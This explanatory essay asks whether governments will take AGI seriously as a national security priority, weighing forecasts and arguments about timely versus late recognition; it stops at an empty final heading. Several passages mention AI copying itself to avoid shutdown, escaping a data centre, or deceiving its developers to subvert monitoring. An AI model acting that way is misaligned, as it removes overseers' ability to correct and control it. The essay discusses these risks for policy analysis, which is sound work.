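# Will governments take AGI seriously as a national security priority before it arrives?

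## What it would mean for a government to take AGI seriously

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. By most definitions it does not exist yet, though the leading AI companies openly aim to build it. For more than a decade, people who expect them to succeed have disagreed about whether governments, especially their defence and intelligence services, will recognise AGI's importance before it is built.

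Some think governments will recognise AGI in time, because the signs will be hard to miss and noticing them is the job of security services. Others think governments will recognise it too late, because officials wait for a consensus or a shock that may come only when AGI arrives. A third group expects governments to value AI, buy it and compete over it, but make no plans for AGI.

Whether governments take AGI seriously before it arrives affects who will control it. Private companies do the leading work today, and Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, argued that preventing any person, company or government from abusing AGI's power will take legal changes that could need years to negotiate. The technology could also be stolen. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if a company soon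 trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. An article in AI Frontiers' *Peace & Security* collection warns that keeping foreign states out would take stronger security than anyone has yet achieved. Government recognition of AGI's importance also affects whether states race or cooperate, perhaps well before AGI exists. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest risks lie in that ambiguous earlier period.

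### What the terms cover

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The general idea has changed little since, but people disagree about the threshold, mostly about which humans the machine has to match.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts human psychological tests to score AI on each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory the biggest gap; both models are now old. Expert surveys have often used "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to do most human professions at least as well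 as a typical person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI much more strictly, as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as the human. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term only for AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

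Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades how well and how widely a system performs, from "emerging" to "superhuman", instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. It grades autonomy separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this design with making it harder to move the goalposts, but points out that there is no set procedure for changing the levels and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the company that wrote them. This is a practical problem for a government, because two advisers who both brief a minister on "AGI by 2035" may mean quite different systems.

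Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, although since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI in general. Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI, because many copies of an AI that matches a laboratory's best researchers could run at once. Bengio describes the result as the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. He says some experts expect the transition to take between a few months and a few years.

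The national security establishment consists of a state's defence, intelligence and foreign policy bodies, their political heads and the legislators who oversee them. A strategic asset is something that a state believes can change the balance of power, and so tries to acquire, protect or deny to rivals. This definition depends on the state's belief, which can be wrong. A state can pursue something that turns out to be worthless, or overlook something that decides the next war.

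### Five levels of commitment

Giving a speech about AGI takes a government almost no effort, but guarding a laboratory against foreign spies or passing a law that lets officials stop a company's work takes a great deal. A five-level scale distinguishes talk from commitment. The examples below come from an imaginary country.

| Level | What the government does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Leaders speak of AGI | The prime minister tells parliament that AGI may arrive within ten years |
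| Assessment | Staff have the job of forecasting it | The intelligence service assigns eight analysts to estimate, every quarter, how close each foreign laboratory is |
| Organisation | A body has a mandate for it | The cabinet creates an office that must keep a plan ready for the first credible claim of AGI |
| Resources | Budget, computing power, and physical and cyber security go to it | The treasury pays for a state computing centre, and for counter-intelligence officers at the leading private one |
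| Authority | The state holds binding power over development | A statute lets a minister halt the training of a model at a day's notice |

Governments need not reach these levels in order. A government might give itself the power to block dangerous models but hire nobody able to judge when to use it. The top level, authority, could take the form of regulation, partnerships in which companies work under a secured government umbrella, or outright nationalisation. Bengio, who wants governments to have substantial visibility and control, considers all three, though in 2024 he thought nationalisation unlikely.

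In January 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu joined experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere to discuss AGI and national security. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), they talked about which warning signs might mark a shift to more general and autonomous systems, and which "no-regrets" steps the government could take now. This was informed attention, but a discussion does not give anyone a post, a budget or a legal power.

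### Tool, asset or hazard

The scale doesn't specify what a government takes seriously, and there are three possibilities. It may see present AI as a useful tool for translating intercepted messages, finding software flaws or planning supplies. It may see AGI as an asset to win, on the theory that whoever gets it first will gain a lasting lead. Or it may see AGI as a hazard to contain, including any AGI that its own companies or armed forces build.

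A government can reach the fifth level on one of these without reaching the first on another. For example, a defence ministry might give every officer a chatbot and spend billions on autonomous drones, but assign nobody to study what happens if a machine can do the officers' thinking for them. That ministry would be taking AI very seriously while doing nothing about AGI. Another state might run a secret programme to reach AGI first and assume that accidents only happen to less careful countries. So a large military AI budget is weak evidence, taken alone, that a government has recognised AGI, and a crash programme to build AGI is weak evidence that it has recognised the danger.

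Bengio's paper describes superintelligence as both an asset and a hazard. It could bring "unequaled strategic advantages", but it could also escape human control. An AI that aimed to survive, even as one goal among several, would have reason to copy itself across the internet and stop people from switching it off. Bengio identifies four kinds of threat: adversaries who use AI for attacks, damage to democratic processes, the seizure of power by whoever controls the first superintelligence, and loss of control to the AI itself. Racing to beat an adversary at best addresses only the first, and Bengio thinks it could greatly worsen the other three.

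A state that wants to win the race to AGI will favour speed and secrecy, while one that wants to contain the technology will favour a slower pace, outside inspection and agreements that rivals can verify. Bengio noted in 2024 that no reliable way to verify an AI treaty existed. Protection against theft is the main measure that serves both aims, but the companies still fall short on it. The AI Futures Project judged in August 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet merit the security grade for protection against criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees, partly because the companies were not secure against their own AI agents.

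### Why "before it arrives" has no agreed date

People disagree about which milestones matter as well as how to define AGI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several things people may mean when they ask how long is left: the time until some system has a given ability, until AI changes the physical world, until AI runs AI research without people, or until a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome. The last deadline matters most to a government, and it could come well before officials agree that AGI exists.

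The models of late 2026 are closer to AGI in some kinds of work than in others. They do best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability by "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a human would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success in May 2026, about double the record of a few weeks earlier.

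*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but judgment lagged. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

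The result that moved forecasters most came from a study inside Anthropic. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined the company's performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance tentatively explains about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and dropping to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)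 discloses. AP (2026) reported the headline figure the same day.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times longer than those supported by OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than those supported by Google's. Both sets of numbers could be right, because benchmark tasks are tidier than office work. The two camps disagree about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research through tidy tasks alone, or will stall because it lacks judgment about what to try next.

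Forecasts differ accordingly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists under the institute's strict definition. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance of a date by 2050 gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance by 2050.

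Lifland and colleagues, writing on 10 November, think an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz thinks an automated researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds gives superintelligence within a year.

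Part of this two-decade gap comes from differing definitions, and part from timing, since the survey closed six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The rest is real disagreement, which the forecasters' track records only partly settle. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to move the survey's dates earlier, but a weaker reason to accept 2027, because people who predict 18 months of progress well may not predict the arrival of AGI well. Lifland and colleagues also changed their minds quickly. In August the most bullish of them still gave even odds of an automated researcher before 2029, and the largest single influence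 on the change was the METR report, which gives a wide range and contains redactions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looks especially reliable.

The shortest forecasts also assume that governments won't substantially slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the AI Futures Project states that its dates hold only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no state intervenes to slow it. A government that took the hazard seriously enough to slow development with binding authority could therefore make those dates wrong.

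## The case that governments will recognise AGI in time

Some people think forecasts that leave out state intervention badly underrate governments. They expect evidence of AGI to build up for years before anyone builds it, and officials to have strong reasons to respond. The older version of this argument depends on leaders reacting sensibly to signs of danger. A newer version requires only that leaders want to keep their power, which makes it easier to believe but less comforting.

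### The argument for hope

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* whether the most powerful decision-makers could cope with human-level AI without special efforts by the few people already worried about it. The post contains an "argument for hope", whose basic structure Muehlhauser credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. Slightly reordered, it goes:

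1. Visible signals will probably precede human-level AI.
2. If visible signals precede it, elites will probably take safety measures.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If elites take safety measures, they will manage the creation of AI well.

Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument, and his own answer in a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI*, was "probably not". The argument is still worth examining because later optimists mostly rely on some version of its first two steps.

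The argument for the first step draws on how AI research tends to progress. New ideas often need years of small adjustments before they work well, and performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly risen along smooth curves. Tests that compare machines with people influence public opinion, and machines should pass these tests at an increasing rate as they approach human level. Researchers could also chart how well a system improves itself. If AI succeeds, researchers at the time will probably be able to understand why.

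Thirteen years later, most of this has held up. METR's study of Anthropic comes close to the chart of self-improvement Muehlhauser had in mind. But its redactions suggest that the clearest signals of the last stage before AGI may be visible only to the company itself and to any government that insists on seeing them.

Muehlhauser supported the second step with precedents and incentives. Governments took effective measures against the risk of asteroid strikes, and they put large resources into limiting climate change. Information is also easier to get than it used to be. Personal or tribal selfishness may give politicians more reason to be cautious about AI than to cut emissions, because an AI that escapes control could kill them, while climate change mostly harms strangers and descendants.

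Selfishness is a weaker reason for caution than it looks. A company or country that slows down for safety bears the whole delay itself, while everyone shares the reduction in danger. Climate policy is difficult for the same reason. A selfish actor has reason to be cautious only if it thinks the danger is close and that its own restraint would reduce it.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds because it relies on two "probablys" in a row. If each means 70%, the first two steps imply only that the chance of safety measures is at least 49% (0.7 × 0.7). The chance would be higher if elites might also act without signals.

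The fourth step goes well beyond recognition. Muehlhauser supported it by arguing that leaders can find the best experts with simple rules of thumb such as Nobel prizes, that the easiest AI designs to build may let people adjust the AI's tendency to act, that early AIs could help to solve safety problems, and that arms races can be overcome. Even if all of these are true, "safety measures" could mean anything from a reporting rule to a power to halt training, so the prediction that governments will take them is very vague.

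### Barnett against the "inattentive humanity"

When Muehlhauser wrote, governments had barely reacted to AGI, so there was little behaviour to study. By late 2023 there was some, and Barnett (2023) used it in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* to argue against what he called the "assumption of an inattentive humanity", the usually unstated premise that society will ignore the danger from AI unless a small community of concerned researchers does something drastic.

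One of Barnett's examples is a 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn. In it, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, another AI tries to escape from its data centre, and a medical AI hacks a large cluster of computers. The public forgets all this as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert objected that people understand oil spills, and that one spill doesn't make them fear a series of worse ones. He argued that they would react differently to harm from a new technology that they understand poorly and that gets more powerful every year.

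Schubert calls the general error "sleepwalk bias". Extending a trend is easier than working out what people will do to stop it, so forecasters tend to leave the response out. They also confuse warnings with predictions, so "this will end in disaster unless we act" becomes "this will end in disaster", even though somebody usually does act, as programmers did when they fixed the date bug in the world's computers before 2000. Schubert offers this as one reason to discount pessimism, and accepts that societies sometimes fail to prevent disasters they see coming.

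Barnett traces the assumption to an older picture of how AGI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described a small team that has some deep insights, goes into a basement and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. In that scenario, society would have nothing to react to until the last few weeks or hours. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the basement illustrated how few insights AGI might need and was not a forecast of who would build it. Either way, large companies now sell the public a series of increasingly capable models, which gives officials many chances to notice the progress.

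The essay's main argument is that stronger AI should provoke a bigger reaction than the weak AI of 2023 did. That year, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, Britain held a summit on AI safety, prominent AI scientists signed a statement that mentioned extinction, Congress held a hearing, and an open letter called for a pause in scaling up models. AI was still relatively harmless then and had almost no effect on the economy. Barnett thought the timing showed that impressive language models had prompted the reaction, more than any special push by campaigners.

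He gave three reasons to expect this to continue. People think ahead and often take advice from well-informed experts. AI's abilities will grow noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to demonstrate how particular models fail. And AI not killing everyone is "a natural thing for people to care about".

Nearly all the events on Barnett's list show only attention, the lowest level of commitment. The executive order went further, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An early critic pointed out that the declaration from the British summit was vague and barely touched on loss of control. Barnett answered that the claim concerned a trajectory, that a government's response should be judged against how capable and visible AI is at the time, and that in 2023 its effects were still tiny. This is a fair reply, but by the same reasoning, AI that speeds up its own development should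 now be drawing a far stronger response than the chatbots of 2023 did.

Barnett also gave a 60 to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States will adopt AI safety regulations that include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His range rises to about 75 to 94% if AI transforms the world before that date. A deceptive model might behave well in tests and pursue other aims when it can get away with it. The methods Barnett had in mind for detecting this include testing the model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its internal weights to make it "drunk", using a separate AI as a lie detector, and making many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one exposes the others.

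The forecast has eight years left to run, and the early evidence is mixed. Within two years of the essay, California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly says these incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. A rule on AI deception therefore arrived quickly, but it requires companies to disclose only the deception they discover, which is weaker than the duty to look for it that Barnett forecast.

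Crowd forecasts depend heavily on the wording. *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, lists a question much like Barnett's at 82%. The page's own question resolved to "no" because the US had no law or order by then intended to make it illegal for companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Mandatory GCR-focused evals for AI systems* gives only a 45% chance to a stricter outcome, that before 2035 the United States will require accredited bodies to evaluate certain AI systems for global catastrophic risks. The same page puts a US government veto over the deployment of frontier AI by 2028 at 30%. Forecasters seem fairly confident that there will be some rule, but much less confident that it will give anyone the power to block AI systems.

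Barnett's prediction does not seem to be wishful thinking. In April 2024 he listed, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, ideas that made him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation. The 2023 essay expresses more concern about hasty rules based on a poor understanding of the technology than about neglect. Its example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the copying infringed no copyright. Some people think this discouraged cryptography research around the world and made computer systems less secure.

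### Self-interest in place of wisdom

Muehlhauser's second step and Barnett's essay both depend on leaders caring about the danger, but the security version of the case does not. Its best-known statement is "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project".

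In the chapter's rough schedule, the mood in Washington turns sombre "around 26/27 or so" and the project is under way by "late 26/27/28". An intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and speed it up enormously, follows by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. The prediction therefore cannot be proved wrong before the end of 2028. The schedule also leaves the government only about a year between the start of its project and the explosion. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect an automated researcher in 2027, a project that began in 2028 would fit Aschenbrenner's schedule but start too late to control the event it was meant to control.

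Aschenbrenner expects recognition to spread as each leap in ability convinces more scientists, executives and officials. He thinks frightening demonstrations will help, such as an AI that guides novices in making biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself, and that the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated American laboratories may help too. He compares this to the Covid pandemic. New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows when infections were growing exponentially, but within a few weeks the whole country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner also cites the Manhattan Project, which began in earnest more than two years after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt.

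He thinks the project could involve literal nationalisation, but that a joint venture is more likely, with the companies tied to the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. On the five-level scale, he is predicting both resources and authority, which makes his prediction far bolder than Barnett's.

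Aschenbrenner's other predictions have done well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, who lists several from 2024 that have come true: AI infrastructure spending rivalling the US defence budget, Chinese spies targeting AI companies, software firms struggling as AI automates their work, and AI outperforming people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that has profited from such predictions. This record is better evidence of his judgment about technology and markets than about Washington. The spying prediction is the most relevant, because he named the exposure of Chinese infiltration as a likely trigger for a government AGI project.

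Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, reaches a similar conclusion from more general premises. His short post *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) points out that governments don't have to build AGI to control it, because they still have a monopoly on force. In 2025 Herd developed this into a longer argument. States exist largely to look after their security, and they obsess over it. National security officials think about the balance of power for a living, so they will probably see what AGI could do before elected politicians do. Once they believe it is coming, they will want to control it and keep it from others.

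Herd thinks the first steps would take little effort. Two officials might visit each leading laboratory, explain that their bosses would like to follow its progress, and add that everyone would prefer to keep Congress out of it. The laboratory would have good reason to cooperate because it would know that laws on military technology could apply to its work. As AGI seemed closer, governments could move from informal monitoring to control. Herd cites nuclear weapons, missile technology and cryptography as cases where governments intervened once a technology was obviously important. They slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and missile technology moderately. They failed to slow the spread of cryptography, but their attempt still supports the narrower claim that security services try to control such technologies.

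Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that any government with a powerful AI company inside its borders starts with far more hard power than the company and can monitor what the company does. When the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful, the government can take it over by force or threaten to.

None of this requires leaders to be wise. A president need not care about future generations, understand how an AI might deceive its makers, or trust the experts who worry about it. The president only has to believe that AGI would bring great power and that someone else is close to having it. A cynical president might even move faster than a conscientious one, because a company that could defy the state would threaten the president's own position. This makes the security version more robust than Muehlhauser's second step, but it also supports a different conclusion. Self-interest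 gives a government a reason to take control of AGI, but may not lead it to take safety measures.

Self-interest also gives governments only a motive. Officials still have to believe that AGI is feasible and near, so the argument depends as much as Muehlhauser's on visible signals and on people in government who can interpret them. *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are...*, a forum question about companies that openly pursue AGI, suggests that belief may come slowly because AGI might have looked to governments like Mars colonies or fusion power, another grand ambition of technology companies. A reply points out that governments do take SpaceX's ordinary business seriously, but ignore its plans for Mars because these seem unlikely to work and would matter little to national security if they did. This implies that governments should stop being indifferent to AGI once it looks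 achievable.

That defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any government's silence can be explained by saying its officials aren't convinced yet. The fair test is whether governments do more as the evidence grows. Self-interest can also lead to inaction, because a government that believes its own companies are ahead may decide that the surest way to stay ahead is to leave them alone.

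### Noticing AGI and handling it well

Even people who expect governments to recognise AGI in time think the response may be bad. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and describes the response to Covid as late, crude and blunt. Barnett thinks politicians could take aggressive action on AI that is so poorly designed that it hardly changes the chance of human extinction. Covid is also a less reassuring precedent than it first appears, because a government can close schools and send out money within weeks, but it can't train counter-intelligence officers or build a secure computing centre that fast.

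Barnett replies that governments can correct their mistakes. If deception by AI is a hard problem, researchers will show this by building small models that deceive, and regulators will adjust their policies as the evidence accumulates. This works if the danger grows slowly enough for several rounds of trial and error. Aschenbrenner expects the situation to shift every week during the intelligence explosion, so he can't make the same argument and doesn't try to. He isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but thinks that leaving superintelligence to start-ups is closer to "praying for the best". He also argues that an earlier start would help, because officials will need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and learn the subject. He treats it as inevitable that the government will take AGI seriously, but thinks the timing is uncertain and very important.

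A government may also recognise AGI as an asset and miss the hazard. This problem is worse for the security version of the case, in which the desire to beat a rival motivates the government to act. *Against Aschenbrenner* bases this objection on Nathan Sears's study of how states handled threats to humanity's existence in the twentieth century. Sears argued that states did too little about these threats because a narrative of protecting the nation through military force and deterrence prevailed over one of protecting humanity. On this account, a security establishment that recognises the importance of AGI could make the danger worse, since it would treat the technology as a weapon to get first.

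*Against Aschenbrenner* also disputes the claim that the prediction of a government project is merely descriptive. It calls the prediction performative, meaning that it makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) gives this some support. It reports growing calls for government involvement after Aschenbrenner's essay, including a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. But it also says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, so Aschenbrenner popularised it but did not invent it. A forecast that persuades officials to act can still come true, so the objection is mainly a reason to doubt that this kind of recognition is desirable.

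Aschenbrenner answers that the hazard itself requires a government project. Competing private companies may all race through the intelligence explosion, whereas a merged effort with a clear lead could "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. It would also stop thieves from handing the same system to less careful governments. The argument is weakest in assuming that the government would be willing to slow down. Having started the project out of fear of China, it would have to slow the work while still afraid of China, based on test results that Aschenbrenner himself expects to be ambiguous.

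Herd makes the more modest claim that even a purely selfish government might reduce the danger from AGI by shutting others out, because fewer projects would mean fewer chances for one to lose control of its system or for someone to misuse it. Herd weighs this against a more hostile race between states and the risk that a few people end up with permanent power. Herd also thinks governments are unlikely to worry about human extinction out of moral duty, and distinguishes telling them how powerful AGI could be from telling them how dangerous it is. Herd has not decided whether telling them about its power is worthwhile.

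## The case that recognition will come too late

Even a cynical president has to believe that AGI is near before trying to take control of it. People who expect recognition to come too late think forming this belief is the hard part. In their view, officials can keep waiting as evidence builds up, because each is unsure what colleagues make of it, has more urgent work, or would get no credit for being right early.

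### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) made the best-known argument for this view in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who sat alone, 75% reacted, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, so everyone sees the others looking calm.

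Yudkowsky notes that visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm, but the alarm gets people out of the building because it creates common knowledge. Everybody knows there may be a fire, knows that the others know, and can leave without looking foolish. He concludes that people who hesitate at smoke think they doubt there is a fire, when they are mostly afraid of embarrassment. If doubt were holding them back, they would hesitate more at an alarm, since it is the weaker evidence.

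Yudkowsky predicted that there would be signs of AGI's approach, but that nothing short of a working AGI would be a sign that everyone accepts and knows that everyone else accepts. One reason is that even inventors often can't tell how close they are. In 1901, two years before he and his brother first flew, Wilbur Wright told him that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, three years before he oversaw a chain reaction in uranium, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain one. Not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether success is two years away or fifty. Experts outside the leading project find it even harder to tell, because the date depends on the best ideas anyone has, which they may never have heard of.

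Signs of progress are also open to argument. When a machine first does something impressive, either AI has advanced or the task was easier than it looked. Often the task was easier, because the tasks machines learn to do first tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov mostly showed that chess was easier than it had looked. He took AlphaGo's success at the board game Go more seriously because its methods were more general, but he didn't know whether it meant AGI was ten years away, and thought nobody else did either.

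Yudkowsky gathered from leading scientists' articles what would convince them that AGI was imminent, and none of it would give officials much warning. The scientists would need to see how to build AGI with their current tools, which will happen when somebody has nearly built it. Their own work would have to stop feeling difficult, but companies pay them to work on whatever is still difficult. Or AI would have to impress them as intelligent in ways that still seem magical, which would more or less require AGI itself.

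He also doubted that people who confidently called AGI distant were relying on any model of progress. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI couldn't achieve within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered. One said AI wouldn't reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. AI scored 50 to 60% on them at the time, and a system soon reached 70%.

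Yudkowsky found the same weakness in a survey of 352 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. A random subset, asked about every task instead of every occupation, said 44 years. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because, as readers pointed out, the people asked about occupations first had to date the automation of several particular jobs, which may have pushed back their final answer.

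Yudkowsky was writing mainly for researchers who put off work on safety, but his argument fits officials at least as well, since their careers depend on what others think of their judgment. His "law of continued failure" applies directly to institutions. Under this law, a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit number won't become careful after a hundred million of those numbers leak, because a country able to learn that lesson wouldn't have made the mistake. By the same reasoning, governments that ignored AGI when it seemed thirty years away will also ignore uncertain signs that it is five years away. Yudkowsky warns, in a passage highlighted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), that people who wait will, in the average case, do nothing "until after it's essentially over".

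### People often act without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), who had led the survey of AI researchers, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that people rarely escape danger in this way, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by impassive actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until a person in a vest told them what to do, then promptly obeyed. Grace thinks that when alarms work, it is mostly because they wake people up, the noise is unbearable, they give a cautious person something objective to point to, or an authority has ordered everyone out.

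Without a fire alarm, concern usually builds through conversation. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Grace believes societies do much the same, and in two past cases they acted without a moment when everyone agreed. A few scientists began to worry about certain recombinant DNA experiments, and the argument escalated until the field held the Asilomar conference on the risks, though some colleagues objected to the end. Small groups were already investigating damage to the ozone layer when the US National Academy of Sciences backed their theory in 1976, and several countries then banned CFCs, the chemicals responsible.

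Grace doesn't think this process is healthy. She tentatively accepts that fear of looking scared makes people too slow, and admits that gradual escalation "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. She also notes that the students who ignored the smoke didn't report hiding any fear. They had decided it was steam or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. An official who dismisses AGI as hype may be just as sincere, so urging officials to be braver may not help much.

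Her reply refutes the claim that people without an alarm will do nothing until the end, but it is weaker against the claim that they will act late. Eleven years passed between the academy's report on ozone and the 1987 treaty that restricted CFCs internationally, a delay the world could tolerate because the damage built up slowly. The biologists had an easier task than governments have with AGI, because they could pause their own experiments.

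Grace's most useful point for governments is that people can build alarms in advance. Someone who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't look frightened, and neither do the people who later follow it, since they are only obeying it. A government could decide now which test results would trigger which measures, though officials would still have to agree on the rule.

### Muehlhauser's three doubts

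In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* Muehlhauser rejected the argument for hope for three reasons that don't depend on embarrassment. He objected that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, that there was more than a 10% chance of AI arriving without visible signals, and that whatever safety measures elites took would probably be insufficient.

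His examples of failure were the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. But climate change also appears among the reasons for hope, and in Iraq the United States acted too readily on weak evidence of a threat. The examples are better evidence that elites handle serious matters badly than that they notice them late.

The worry that AGI will arrive with little visible warning is somewhat weaker now. In 2017, Yudkowsky gave substantial weight to a scenario in which, as with the atomic bomb, there would be little sign of AGI outside a secret project until somebody used it. Companies have instead sold their models openly. Muehlhauser's doubt that governments will take adequate measures is the hardest to dismiss, because a government can act early and still do too little, as California's rule on AI deception shows.

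The opinions Muehlhauser collected in *Elites and AI* came mostly from his own circle, and he warned that they represented no particular group. The cryptographer Wei Dai pictured elites scrambling at the last minute to slow AI down, probably too late to make a difference. The economist James Miller imagined the American and Chinese militaries both rushing towards superhuman AI, despite knowing that haste could destroy the world, because each would gain by going fast whatever the other did. Private investors would have a similar reason to ignore the danger, since they would profit if reckless AI development succeeded, and their losses wouldn't matter if it killed everyone. Robin Hanson, another economist, found Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely.

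Of these, only Dai's is a prediction of late recognition. Miller's generals race because they understand early what AGI could do. The optimists disagreed with both. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that human-level AI was coming, and governments to grow more concerned as it did. Anna Salamon of MIRI argued that people have a strong incentive to solve the problem together because nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone, whereas somebody would have profited if Germany had won the war with an atomic bomb. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who was otherwise gloomy about technology, took hope from the US decision to give up biological weapons without asking for anything in return.

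### Why governments did not seem to mind

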